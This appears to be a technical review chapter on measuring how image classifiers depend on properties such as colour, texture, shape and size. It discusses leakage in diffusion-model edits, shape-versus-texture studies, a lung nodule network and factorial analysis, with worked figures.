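| Response to ten steps of colour | Response per unit of brightness | Error from leakage | Measured change | Measured change per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.02 |
| +0.2 | 0 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.02 |
| −0.2 | 0.05 | +0.2 | 0 | 0 |

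The network in the top row does not respond to colour, but leakage makes it appear to respond by 0.02 per step, the same as the network in the middle row, which does respond. The network in the bottom row responds to colour as strongly as the middle one, but leakage hides the response completely. Leakage can therefore produce false findings of insensitivity as well as sensitivity.

The permutation test does not rule out an effect of brightness. If brightness rises steadily with the guidance scale, so does the top network's output, and the result will be highly significant.

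The formula can also help correct a measurement. A researcher who knows that the edit adds 4 units of brightness can brighten the original picture by 4 units without changing its colour. If the output rises by 0.2, leakage through brightness explains the whole measured change in the top row and leaves −0.2 for colour in the bottom row. This works only for properties that someone thought to measure and that can change separately. Darkening a dog's fur, by definition, lowers the dog's average brightness. It also lowers the picture's total brightness, unless something else gets lighter. In the cats and dogs study, the background edit is a rough control for this, because it darkened the picture but was not meant to darken the fur.

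### Measured leakage in editing models

In the appendix to their study, Penzel and Denzler describe edits that failed. They asked the editing model to darken or brighten the background of other photographs while keeping the fur colour unchanged. In one case, the background hardly changed but the animal did. In another, the background changed as requested, but so did the whole animal. They tried various settings without success. They think such edits were rare among the artificial before-and-after pictures the model was trained on.

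They then switched to plain image processing, making pixels lighter or darker the closer they were to the edge of the picture. With these edits, the background scores were again significant and mostly far below the fur scores, but the unbiased network's background score for light dogs was .0029, nearly half its fur score. At the strongest settings, this network classified some of the dogs as cats. The researchers suspect that the edits had darkened the animals too. If so, hand-made edits can also change more than the intended property.

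The guidance scale itself causes leakage. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) studies diffusion models that receive a list of attributes, such as smiling, male and young, instead of a written instruction. To make a young man smile, one changes only the smiling attribute, but the guidance formula multiplies the effect of the whole list. As the scale goes up, the man smiles more, and he may also look more male and younger. In the paper's examples, strong guidance towards a smile made one person look older, added glasses and changed the person's identity. On mammograms, editing breast density increased the number of circular skin markers.

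Their remedy is to split the list into groups and give each group its own scale. The attribute being edited, with anything it causes, gets a high scale, and the rest get a low one. This requires no retraining. To measure the result, the researchers used separate classifiers and recorded how much more cleanly these could detect each attribute after guidance, in points of a score for which 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. On chest X-rays, an edit to the patient's sex had these side effects on the other attributes:

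| Method | Side effect, in points |
|---|---|
| single guidance scale | 10.7 |
| hierarchical autoencoder | 9.0 |
| improved hierarchical autoencoder | 5.7 |
| separate scales | 0.6 |

With separate scales, the intended attribute still gained 7.6 points. Editing the disease raised its detection by 18.8 points, again with a side effect of 0.6. For celebrity faces, smiling gained 13.1 points with a side effect of −1.5 on "male", compared with 12.9 and +3.0 for a competing diffusion method. The improvements are large, but only for attributes on the list. Someone also has to specify which attributes affect which, and the mathematical justification assumes that the groups are independent of each other given the partly noisy image. Xia and colleagues choose the scales by trial.

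This kind of leakage affects some measures more than others. Suppose an edit to the smile also makes men look more male and women more female, and a network responds only to sex. Its output will go up for the men and down for the women. In a balanced set of photographs these changes cancel, so the CaCE of smiling will be about zero, as it should be. The expected property gradient magnitude uses absolute values, which can't cancel, so it will show an effect for every face. The editor that Penzel and Denzler used works from written instructions, and its leakage may be different. But they too change the property by raising a guidance scale, so any side effect that grows with the scale will grow with the edit.

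Edits can also follow correlations in the training pictures. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) used two diffusion methods to try to add beards to photographs of women, a combination that rarely occurs in the celebrity collection. A separate classifier detected a beard in 75% of the pictures edited with the older method, though the beards looked pasted on, and in only 1.3% of those edited with their own method. When they tried to change women into men, their method removed the make-up but kept long hair, because some men in the collection have long hair.

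Oueslati and colleagues count the missing beards as a strength because they want plausible pictures. For measuring sensitivity, this is a serious problem, as with a generator that ignores its labels, because every network will seem insensitive to beards on women. The edits still changed the pictures. The average pixel difference from the original was 0.0182, slightly more than the 0.0156 in the main comparison, where most edits succeeded, so any response of a network to these pictures would be due to something other than a beard. A network that responds to make-up would also appear to respond to "male".

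Another approach is to edit one component of a picture's description at a time. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, take a large pre-trained network such as CLIP, which turns a picture into a list of numbers z. They also need a dictionary of directions v₁, v₂ and so on in the space of such lists. An edit moves z along one direction,

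z′ = z + δ vₖ

and a diffusion model draws the picture that belongs to z′. The researchers limit δ so that the component stays within the range found in real pictures. They illustrate the alternative with a network that detects blond hair in celebrity photographs, where blond hair often goes with being female and wearing heavy make-up. Methods that have only one direction per network tend to change the hair and the apparent gender together.

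A direction doesn't necessarily correspond to a named property. If labels are available, one can choose directions that track them. Otherwise, one can use the directions in which the pictures vary most, but Bender and colleagues concede that these aren't guaranteed to mean anything. They also use a published dictionary of 6,144 directions with automatically assigned names. Several of these names turned out to be wrong when they edited pictures to test a network that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars. Directions labelled "bin" and "travelling" changed the body of the car, and the one labelled "tracks" produced a view straight down a receding track rather than rails in general.

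They count an edit as evidence only if it changes the network's answer and they can show that the intended component moved. The "tracks" direction passed this check 40 times. When they retrained the network to ignore that direction, its average accuracy over cars with and without the view down the track rose from 96.4% to 97.2%, which suggests that the original network used it. The check would catch the missing beards, but it confirms only that the intended component moved. The picture may also have changed in other ways.

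### What the training pictures leave undetermined

Better training on more photographs wouldn't remove all of these errors. Pan and Bareinboim illustrate their impossibility result with age and grey hair. In their invented population, 40% of old people and 20% of young people have grey hair. Take a young man whose hair isn't grey and make him old. Three models that fit the population perfectly give three different probabilities that his hair will turn grey:

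| How the model determines hair colour | Probability of grey hair after ageing |
|---|---|
| the same hidden factor sets both age and hair colour, so an edit to age leaves hair alone | 0 |
| age affects hair, and anyone with grey hair when young would also have it when old | 0.25 |
| age affects hair, and grey hair when young is unrelated to grey hair when old | 0.4 |

The last two models even agree on the causal graph. With that graph, the population figures only narrow the answer to between 0.25 and 0.5. 80% of people wouldn't have grey hair if they were young, and 40% would if they were old. These groups overlap in at least 20% and at most 40% of the population, and dividing by 80% gives the range.

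For a network that responds only to grey hair, the effect of ageing this man is therefore undetermined. The average effect over everyone is less ambiguous, since it is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 in both of the models in which age affects hair. The expected property gradient magnitude is a measure for single images, so it is subject to the greater ambiguity of individual effects. Penzel and Denzler acknowledge that Pan and Bareinboim's result applies to their editor.

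Asking for an edit to age that leaves hair colour alone might avoid the question, but this works only for properties that have labels. In another of Pan and Bareinboim's examples, half of all people smile, whatever their age. One model keeps a person's expression the same when it changes their age, and another always reverses it, so that a serious young man becomes a smiling old one. Both models produce the same collection of labelled photographs, so no number of them could show which model is right.

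In Pan and Bareinboim's method, the user chooses a set of properties to preserve, called the care set. The method keeps changes in these properties within the range that the data and the causal graph allow. This limits the care set's terms in the leakage sum, but the other terms can still take any value.

### Checking an edit

No image editor is guaranteed to handle every property correctly, so the edited pictures need checking. The most informative check is to measure the intended property and the others in every picture of the series. If the intended property hasn't changed, a flat output doesn't show that the network is insensitive to it. If other properties have changed, the leakage sum should include those changes, along with separate estimates of the network's sensitivity to them. A formula can measure brightness or area, but measuring make-up or apparent age requires another trained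 network, which may have its own biases. For example, a make-up detector that partly responds to hair colour will indicate a change in make-up when only the hair has changed.

A sham edit puts the picture through the same process without asking for a change in the property. The instruction might be to leave the picture as it is, with the guidance scale rising over the same range. If the output changes by 0.05 under the sham edit and by 0.30 under the real one, processing alone could account for about a sixth of the effect. A sham edit can't reveal side effects that come with the instruction, such as make-up that disappears when the instruction asks for a man. One can test for these by introducing the suspected side effect deliberately, like the 4 units of brightness in the invented example.

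One can also reverse the edit and compare the result with the original. Xia and colleagues did this and found that errors grew as they increased a single guidance scale. In one case, a face looked older after its sex was edited and then edited back. But recovering the original is only weak evidence that the edit changed nothing else. An editor that adds make-up whenever it turns a man into a woman, and removes it whenever it does the reverse, can restore the original perfectly even though both edits changed more than sex.

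Checking edited images by eye catches obvious failures, such as the replaced animal, and Penzel and Denzler consider human oversight necessary for now. They selected their ten cats and ten dogs by checking that the edits mainly affected the fur. This makes the results for those animals more trustworthy but limits them to photographs that the editor handles well. People also miss small changes that networks respond to. A brightness increase of 4 grey levels out of 255 would be hard to see, but it produced the whole effect in the invented example.

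Finally, one can repeat the measurement with several methods of changing the property. If a diffusion model, a hand-made recolouring and a pair of real photographs all produce a similar change in the output, that change is unlikely to be a side effect of just one method. The methods should have as little in common as possible, because generative models trained on the same photographs may share side effects.

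## Removing or suppressing shape, texture, colour and size

Whereas an edit gives a property a new value, suppression degrades the property until little of it is left, and researchers measure how much worse the network then performs its task. Suppression needs no image-editing model, because a few lines of code can blur a photograph or cut it into pieces. But like an edit, it has leakage, and it rarely removes the property completely. Most studies of this kind deal with shape and texture. The best-known one moved away from suppression because networks often perform poorly on images unlike those they were trained on.

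### A cat with the skin of an elephant

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) compared people with four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. People and networks recognised almost all of the test objects, both in colour and in greyscale. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes of the objects and on line drawings of their edges. This could mean that the networks needed texture, or only that silhouettes and line drawings were unlike their training images.

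The researchers therefore made pictures that looked more like photographs, but in which shape and texture indicated different objects. They used style transfer to combine 160 pictures of objects with 48 of textures, all from 16 everyday categories. This method adjusts a picture until a network's internal activations match those for the object, and the correlations among the activations match those for the texture. One of the 1,280 results has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, gave it a 64% probability of being an Indian elephant.

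People saw each picture for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of the 16 categories, with no instruction to follow either cue. The score counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

shape preference = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9%, ResNet-50 scored 22.1%, and the other three networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. The researchers then trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs redrawn in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. Its score rose to 81%, which suggests the preference for texture came from the training photographs rather than the network's design.

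This test, known as cue conflict, measures which property a network prefers when shape and texture disagree, not how much it relies on either in an ordinary photograph, where an elephant's shape and skin agree. The score also doesn't show how often the network recognises either one. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that names the shape in 8% of the pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that manages 80% and 20%. The score also depends on which answers are permitted. When they restricted convolutional networks to a preselected set of categories, the networks named the shape in 20% of the cue-conflict pictures and the texture in 30%, on average. With all 1,000 ImageNet categories permitted, the figures were 4% and 21%. The shape preference calculated from these averages falls from 40% to 16%, although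 the networks and pictures are the same.

An earlier experiment had a similar problem. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, by Baker, Lu and colleagues, tested the network VGG-19 on 40 silhouettes, each filled with the texture of a different object, and allowed any of 1,000 categories as an answer. The network's top answer matched the shape in five pictures and the texture in four. Counting only those nine pictures gives a shape preference of 56%, which would be a poor summary of the test because the top answer matched neither cue in the other 31.

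### Three objections to the conflict pictures

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the experiment by Geirhos and colleagues. One is that style transfer carries over colours and pieces of outline as well as texture, so a boat made of chair texture contains recognisable bits of chair. This seems right, and the problem comes partly from how the original experiment defined texture. For man-made objects, Geirhos and colleagues used pictures of many copies side by side, and a picture of many bottles still contains the shape of a bottle. Kim and colleagues also found that networks' accuracy on the texture cues was correlated with their accuracy on silhouettes and edges, which they take as a sign that shape leaks into the texture cues.

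Another objection is that style transfer covers the whole picture. The cat's outline appears once, while the elephant skin fills both the cat and the background, so a network that adds up local evidence gets far more evidence for "elephant" than for "cat". Geirhos and colleagues had run a control in which they filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white. People still mostly chose the shape, and the networks' preference for texture became weaker, as expected if the background had contributed to it. The researchers considered these pictures harder to interpret because shape and texture are less clearly distinct in them, so the control doesn't refute the objection or establish how large the effect is.

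The remaining objection is that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. Geirhos and colleagues told one new group to ignore the textures, and its answers were almost the same as under neutral instructions. Another group was told to ignore the shapes and still showed a considerable preference for shape. People's preference therefore doesn't seem to come from uncertainty about the task. However, these groups also used the icons, which may still have had some influence. This objection applies only to people, so it can't explain why ResNet-50 scored 22%.

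### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues propose to drop the conflict and measure how much accuracy a network keeps when one cue is degraded. They use two operations for each property:

| Property | Operation | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| shape | patch shuffle | cuts the picture into a grid of squares and rearranges them at random |
| shape | patch rotation | turns the squares but leaves them in their places |
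| texture | bilateral filter | averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges |
| texture | Gaussian blur | averages each pixel with all nearby pixels |
| colour | greyscale | removes colour |
| colour | channel shuffle | swaps the red, green and blue values |

For the comparison with people, they collected 50 photographs for each of the 16 categories, mostly those that a ResNet50 had classified most confidently. Twenty people saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds each and chose from an alphabetical grid of names instead of icons, with an extra button for "not clear". Each person saw only one version of each photograph. The measure is relative accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy on the originals. These are the results in per cent for people and some of the 12 networks:

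| | Bilateral filter | Shuffle, 3 × 3 grid | Shuffle, 6 × 6 grid | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| people | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 | 99.9 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 92.4 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 92.5 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 89.2 | 87.0 | 24.0 | 98.7 |
| MobileNetV3 | 76.1 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 85.9 |
| vision transformer (ViT) | 92.1 | 93.0 | 63.6 | 97.7 |
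| CLIP | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 98.4 |

The researchers describe the coarse grid as suppressing global shape and the fine grid as suppressing local shape. On this reading, ResNet50 with basic training keeps 80% of its accuracy without texture and 83% without global shape, but only 28% without local shape. They conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, and that this may have looked like a preference for texture in the cue-conflict experiment.

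Better training helps, since ResNet50 keeps 62% with a modern training recipe instead of 28% with the basic one. But EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 do even worse than the basic ResNet50 on the fine grid, although their training was also more elaborate. The transformer does about as well as the better-trained ResNet50, which counts against the common view that transformers are inherently more oriented towards shape. CLIP comes closest to people, possibly because it learned from pictures paired with text.

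The names "global" and "local" can mislead, because the two shape conditions are the same operation at different strengths. The pictures are 224 pixels wide, so the nine squares of the coarse grid are each about 75 pixels wide and the 36 squares of the fine grid are each about 37. The fine grid breaks up a dog's head and also the arrangement of head, body and legs, so the 28% is what remains after damage to both local and global shape. The 83% doesn't show that the network can recognise objects without global shape, since a 75-pixel square may hold a dog's whole head, and that may be enough to identify a dog.

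The results also depend somewhat on the rule for a correct answer. In the main results, a network's answer counted only if its probability exceeded 0.5, while people had no comparable test of confidence. Accepting the most probable category regardless of its probability raised the share kept on the fine grid from 28% to 36% for the standard ResNet50 and from 65% to 75% for ConvNeXtV2. This puts ConvNeXtV2 almost level with people, although the overall pattern across the properties stayed much the same.

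### How much texture and how much shape

Comparing 80% with 28% makes sense only if the filter removed about as much texture as the shuffle removed shape. Burgert and colleagues measured this on 800 ImageNet photographs, with the original photograph scoring 1 on each scale. In the same validation, they included box blur, which replaces each pixel with the plain average of a square around it:

| Operation | Texture left | Shape left |
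|---|---|---|
| bilateral filter | 0.521 | 0.796 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.349 | 0.662 |
| box blur | 0.193 | 0.363 |
| patch rotation, 6 × 6 grid | 1.000 | 0.293 |
| patch shuffle, 6 × 6 grid | 1.000 | 0.176 |

The filter left about half of the measured texture, but the shuffle left less than a fifth of the measured shape. The standard ResNet50 lost 20.5 points of relative accuracy under the filter and 72.4 under the fine shuffle, about 3.5 times as much. If each loss were proportional to the amount removed, the network would lose 43 points with all the texture removed and 88 with all the shape removed, only about twice as much. But there is no particular reason to expect the losses to be proportional. A network might manage with half of the texture and fail with a tenth, and the filter would then greatly understate its dependence on texture.

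A stronger filter wouldn't solve the problem. Box blur reduces measured texture to 0.193, close to the 0.176 of shape that remains after the shuffle, but it also leaves only 0.363 of the measured shape. A fall in accuracy under box blur could therefore come from the loss of texture or the loss of shape. Burgert and colleagues chose the bilateral filter as a good compromise between removing texture and preserving shape, and they acknowledge that their operations reduce properties without eliminating them.

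The two scales also measure different things. The texture score averages the variance of brightness within small windows and the share of the picture's energy in fine detail, both of which measure the amount of fine variation regardless of where it is. The shape score averages two comparisons of the edges in the altered picture with the edges at the same positions in the original. Moving an object 20 pixels to the right would therefore lower its shape score considerably, although its shape would be unchanged. Rearranging every pixel at random would destroy most textures but leave a lot of fine variation, so the texture score could stay at 1. The figures 0.521 and 0.176 are a useful warning that the doses differ, but dividing by them doesn't put shape and texture on a common scale.

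A better comparison would vary the strength of each operation and plot accuracy against it, as Burgert and colleagues do in their other experiments. The curves show at which strength a network starts to fail, and whether removing one property lowers accuracy more than removing another over the whole range or only at the chosen settings. The curves don't show which strength of blur corresponds to which grid.

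The results also depend on the task. The 80% comes from a test with 16 categories, such as dog and boat. When the researchers used all 1,000 ImageNet categories, which include many breeds of dog, average relative accuracy was 62% under the filter and 24% under the fine shuffle. Texture was therefore more important for the finer distinctions. By this measure, the network still depended more on local shape than on texture in 88% of the categories. Corn, zebra, spider's web and stone wall were among the categories that shuffling affected unusually little, and one can recognise each of them from a small piece.

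### The edges that shuffling adds

Shuffling a picture also adds straight seams where the content changes abruptly. A 6 × 6 grid has ten of them, five in each direction. The texture score can't reflect these seams because the researchers cap it at 1, so a shuffled picture with more fine detail than the original gets the same score as one with an equal amount.

To find out how much the seams matter, Burgert and colleagues took the two-pixel-wide strips along the seams of a shuffled picture and pasted them onto the original. The result has the grid lines, but everything between them is in the right place. These are the relative accuracies for an 8 × 8 grid, in per cent:

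| Network | Seams only | Full shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, basic training | 54.0 | 6.9 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 55.4 | 34.4 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 91.1 | 34.7 |

The researchers conclude that seams alone don't explain the results. This is true for all three networks, but seams account for a large part of the loss in two of them. With basic training, ResNet50 lost 46 points from the seams and 93 from the full shuffle, so the seams caused about half the loss. The share was about two thirds with modern training and about a seventh for ConvNeXtV2. These shares are rough because the strips also interrupt the object's outline slightly, and the effects of seams and rearrangement may not be additive.

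When a network does badly on shuffled pictures, it may depend on local shape, or it may be easily disturbed by straight seams that never occur in ordinary photographs. Training can change its sensitivity to seams without changing its dependence on local shape. Many modern training recipes cut rectangles out of pictures or paste in rectangles from other pictures, and Burgert and colleagues mention this resemblance to patch shuffle as a possible influence on their results. This can't fully explain the results, because the two versions of ResNet50 handled the 8 × 8 seams about equally well, yet the better-trained one still did much better on the rearranged squares.

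### Photographs, medical images and aerial views

Burgert and colleagues applied the same operations to five collections each of everyday photographs, medical images and aerial or satellite views, using ResNet50 throughout. On everyday photographs, shuffling reduced accuracy the most, while the bilateral filter and greyscale had little effect. Results varied more across the medical collections, but removing colour greatly reduced accuracy on most of them. It had no effect on chest X-rays, which are already grey. On the aerial and satellite views, the filter reduced accuracy much more than it did on everyday photographs, and shuffling reduced it less.

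These differences make sense, because the colour of a skin lesion or a stained cell is part of the diagnosis, and a photo of a wheat field still looks like a wheat field after it is cut into squares and rearranged. The differences also show that "convolutional networks rely on shape" is too general a claim, since the same architecture gave a different pattern on each kind of image.

The size of the differences is less certain, because the researchers checked the strength of their operations only on ImageNet photographs. A setting fixed in pixels can have a mild effect on one collection of images and a strong effect on another. For example, a filter that smooths a dog's fur may erase whole houses in an aerial view, where each house is only a few pixels wide. This could count as removing shape if the question is about the house, or texture if it is about the neighbourhood.

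Earlier training also affects a network's sensitivity. Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet reduced the damage from removing texture or colour in aerial views by up to 20%, and increased the damage from shuffling by up to 7%. The images and the task were the same, so the pattern can't be a property of the images alone.

### Leaving only one cue

Another method is to remove everything except the cue of interest. Burgert and colleagues suppressed two properties at a time in everyday photographs. Networks did best when mainly shape remained, worse with texture, and almost failed with colour alone. This fits their other results, but the properties are again suppressed unequally, since the "only shape" condition also leaves about half of the texture.

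Kim and colleagues built a benchmark on this principle. They chose ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clock and hourglass, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberry and brain coral. They made 300 pictures for each, with only the relevant cue. For each picture, they rank all the network's categories from most to least probable and calculate a score of 1 divided by the rank of the correct category. The score is 1 if the correct category comes first, 0.5 if second and 0.01 if hundredth. Averaging the scores separately for shape and texture gives a sensitivity to each, so a network that recognises both cues no longer gets the same result as one that recognises neither.

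By this measure, ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49, which is almost balanced, compared with 0.77 under cue conflict. The pictures are also clearer. People's answers to the texture pictures scored 0.80 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, compared with 0.29 for the texture cues in the older benchmark.

However, the two preferences measure different things. In the new benchmark the cues never compete, so 0.49 means that ResNet-50 recognises the selected shapes about as well as the selected textures. It could still follow texture whenever the two disagree. The balance also depends on the categories, because a different set of ten textures might have been easier or harder. The researchers validated the benchmark partly by checking that training methods meant to encourage the use of shape raised the shape preference. This check is reasonable, but it can't show that the benchmark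 is right in cases where those methods don't have the intended effect.

### Testing global shape directly

A network that resists a change of texture may be using another local detail, such as an eye, rather than the shape of the whole object. In their last experiment, Baker and colleagues disturbed the overall shape of objects but preserved local features, which reduced people's accuracy to 28% but didn't change the networks' answers. When they altered the local contours and kept the overall shape, people had no difficulty but the networks failed. They also warn that a network may encode shape even where other cues outweigh it.

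Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does Resistance to Style-Transfer Equal Global Shape Bias?*, tested this with sets of three pictures. One is an original photograph, and the other two are synthetic pictures with the same local patterns in a different arrangement. The task is to pick the odd one out. For a network F, they compute how far each picture Iᵢ is from the others:

Dᵢ = average over the other two pictures Iⱼ of [1 − cosine similarity of F(Iᵢ) and F(Iⱼ)]

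Here F(I) is the list of activations in the network's last layer, and the network's choice is the picture with the largest D. Suppose the two synthetic pictures have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and of 0.6 and 0.7 to the original. Then D is 0.35 for the original and 0.25 and 0.20 for the synthetic pictures, so the network correctly chooses the original.

Guessing gives 33%, and people reached 85.5%. An ordinary ResNet50 reached 69.4%, but the version trained on repainted photographs, which had the high shape preference under cue conflict, reached only 52.6%. A ResNet50 trained on ordinary photographs plus some repainted ones reached 73.3%, so training on repainted photographs doesn't necessarily make a network worse at this task. However, it doesn't make the network respond to whole objects the way people do. Gradient maps for repainted photographs of an owl showed that such a network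 responded mainly to the eye.

The best result, 93.7%, came from a vision transformer trained to fill in missing parts of pictures. It scored higher than people, which is a reason to be careful about what the test measures. The two synthetic pictures came from the same program, so a network could pick out the original because it is the only real photograph. The test also compares internal activations rather than classifications, so it shows only that a network encodes the arrangement of parts. A network appears to be able to learn to detect a broken arrangement without getting better at naming objects. When Wen and colleagues trained a ResNet50 to tell original photographs from rearranged ones, its score on the test rose to 98.6%, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 77.7%, about the same as the 78.1% of the network trained with repainted photographs.

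### The lung nodule and the sphere

Suppression is more complicated when the properties belong to a single small object. Lung nodules are small growths that are mostly harmless but sometimes early cancers. OxCODE, an Oxford centre for early cancer detection, summarises a *European Radiology* study of how a network called LCP-CNN tells harmless nodules from cancerous ones on CT scans. The study used 10,485 nodules from 4,660 people, and 556 of the nodules were malignant.

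The researchers measured performance by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen malignant nodule gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. LCP-CNN reached 0.936. They compared it with the Brock model, a formula that British guidelines recommend. It calculates risk from the patient's age and sex, the nodule's size, whether its margin is spiky, and several other factors. With diameters that radiologists measured by hand, the Brock model reached 0.873. With two kinds of automatic measurement it reached 0.883 and 0.896, so more accurate measurement of size closes only part of the gap to LCP-CNN.

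OxCODE presents what came next as an experiment on LCP-CNN. But LCP-CNN had never seen altered scans, so the researchers trained a separate, experimental network on them. This network reached 0.926 on intact scans, and one should measure any loss from that figure and not from 0.936:

| Scan | What is left | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| intact | everything | 0.926 |
| nodule and background each filled with a uniform grey | the nodule's size, outline and average density | 0.915 |
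| uniform sphere placed in lung tissue | the nodule's volume and average density, and nearby tissue | 0.889 |
| lung tissue only | tissue 15 mm from the nodule's edge | 0.717 |

Pairing each malignant nodule with each benign one gives about 5.5 million pairs. The fall from 0.926 to 0.915 means that the network puts about 61,000 more of these pairs in the wrong order, which is a small loss given that both the nodule's texture and its surroundings were removed. The researchers conclude that size and shape play the largest part, and that texture and surroundings play a limited one.

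The sphere changes more than shape, however. It replaces an irregular nodule with a round one, a spiky or blurred margin with a smooth one and a varied interior with a uniform one, and it sits in tissue from a different spot. Comparing the sphere with the uniform nodule removes the difference in internal texture, but the backgrounds still differ. The sphere is surrounded by real lung tissue, which probably helped the network, while the uniform nodule has a blank background. The effect of the outline may therefore be larger than the difference of 0.026. A uniform sphere on a blank background would have made a cleaner comparison.

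No condition changes size alone, either. Wherever a nodule or its substitute is visible, it has the original volume. A sphere with the right volume and density raises the AUC from 0.717 to 0.889. Size is probably the main reason, but density contributes an unknown share. One could test size directly by rescaling all the nodules to the same volume and measuring how much the AUC falls, but enlarging a small nodule would also magnify its texture and the irregularities of its margin.

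Suppression can also make a cue look unimportant when the network can get the same information elsewhere, because it measures only what the cue adds to those that remain. The surrounding tissue alone gives an AUC of 0.717, about halfway between guessing and the result for intact scans. The researchers suspect that it reveals the patient's age, emphysema or exposure to pollutants. Yet blanking out both the tissue and the nodule's texture lowers the AUC by only 0.011. The Brock model behaves similarly. It reaches an AUC of 0.686 with only the facts that don't describe the nodule's appearance, such as age and sex, and 0.858 with only those that do.

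Training a network on altered scans makes them less unfamiliar, which is an advantage over showing a network shuffled photographs for the first time. But the test then measures how well a network can learn to use the remaining information, rather than how much a network trained on ordinary scans depends on what was removed. Suppose the ordinary network relies heavily on texture and ignores the outline. A network also trained on scans without texture can learn to use the outline, and may then do almost as well on them. Its AUC of 0.915 would show that the outline contains enough information to predict cancer, even though the ordinary network might fail completely on the same scans. Testing both networks on these scans would help to distinguish the loss of information from the ordinary network's dependence on texture, though the ordinary network could also do poorly partly because the scans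 are unfamiliar.

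## Controlled scenes and designed experiments

Replacing a lung nodule with a sphere changed its outline, interior and surroundings together, because the researchers were editing finished scans. If a program draws the whole image, researchers can set each of these separately. They then know the generating process G exactly, and its inputs are settings they choose, called factors.

In *In-distribution adversarial attacks on object recognition models using gradient-free search* (2021), each scene has one object, one camera and up to four lamps. Ten numbers describe the camera and eleven describe each lamp, so a scene with two lamps has 32 settings. The researchers gave all objects a plain material and kept the background constant, so that neither could reveal what the object was.

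Changing one setting of a scene can change more than one image property. For example, moving the camera back also makes the object smaller in the frame. Properties that are entangled by definition stay entangled in a rendered image. Some changes of setting don't alter the image at all, such as moving the point the camera looks at further along the line of sight.

The way a program draws a property can also affect the measured preference. Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, drew polygons with a separately chosen shape, colour and texture, and trained small networks to name them by shape. When they changed one setting in steps, the networks' internal activations responded strongly to shape but not to colour. However, even an untrained network preferred shape when they painted the texture onto the coloured polygon, so they put texture in a fourth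 image channel, alongside red, green and blue. An untrained network then matched objects by shape in 38% of trials, by colour in 42% and by texture in 20%. Without this baseline, a researcher could mistake a preference caused by the image format for a learned one.

### Main effects and interactions

With three settings that each have a low and a high value, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. An experiment that includes them all is a full factorial design. NIST's *Fractional factorial designs*, a section of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives eight results for three unnamed factors. Suppose they are the size of a drawn object, its position and the strength of a lamp, and that the results are a network's scores:

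| Size | Position | Lamp | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| small | left | weak | 33 |
| large | left | weak | 63 |
| small | right | weak | 41 |
| large | right | weak | 57 |
| small | left | strong | 57 |
| large | left | strong | 51 |
| small | right | strong | 59 |
| large | right | strong | 53 |

The main effect of size is the average score for large objects minus the average for small ones, or 56 − 47.5 = 8.5. Position and lamp don't distort this comparison, because each combination of the two occurs once with a large object and once with a small one. By the same calculation, the main effect is 1.5 for position and 6.5 for the lamp.

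But 8.5 does not describe the effect of enlarging any object in the table. Under the weak lamp, enlarging the object raises the score by 23 on average, while under the strong lamp it lowers the score by 6. Two settings interact when the effect of one depends on the other. The main effect is the average of 23 and −6, and would change if the experiment included more scenes with a strong lamp.

### Dividing up the variation

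Analysis of variance (ANOVA) compares the differences between groups of results with the differences within them. In a one-way ANOVA, the groups are the values of a single setting. The between-group sum adds up, for every image, the squared difference between its group's average and the overall average. The within-group sum adds up the squared differences between each image's result and its group's average. Then

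F = [between-group sum / (groups − 1)] / [within-group sum / (images − groups)]

If a setting has no effect on the group averages, F is usually around 1. For size in the table above, F is 144.5 / (559/6), or about 1.6, which is far from significant with eight images. The interaction with the lamp counts as within-group variation here, which lowers F for size. F also grows with the number of images, so it measures how clearly an effect stands out from the other variation, not how large the effect is. Repeating the experiment 100 times with identical results would raise F to about 206, although the effect of size would still be 8.5.

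Sobol indices express the same idea as shares of the variance. Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, give two for each setting p, where E is an average over the remaining settings:

first-order index = Var[E(f | p)] / Var(f)

total index = 1 − Var[E(f | all settings except p)] / Var(f)

The first-order index is the share of the variance that p accounts for by itself. The total index adds every interaction that involves p. For size in the table, the two indices are 0.21 and 0.87, so most of its influence depends on the other settings. The interaction between size and lamp makes up 60% of the variance.

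These indices depend on which output is measured and on the range of each setting. The disc network in the first section has a score difference of 2s + 3b. Size accounts for 4/13, or 31%, of the variance in that difference, 12% of the variance in the probability and none of the variance in the label. Halving the range of sizes reduces the 31% to 10%, although the network hasn't changed.

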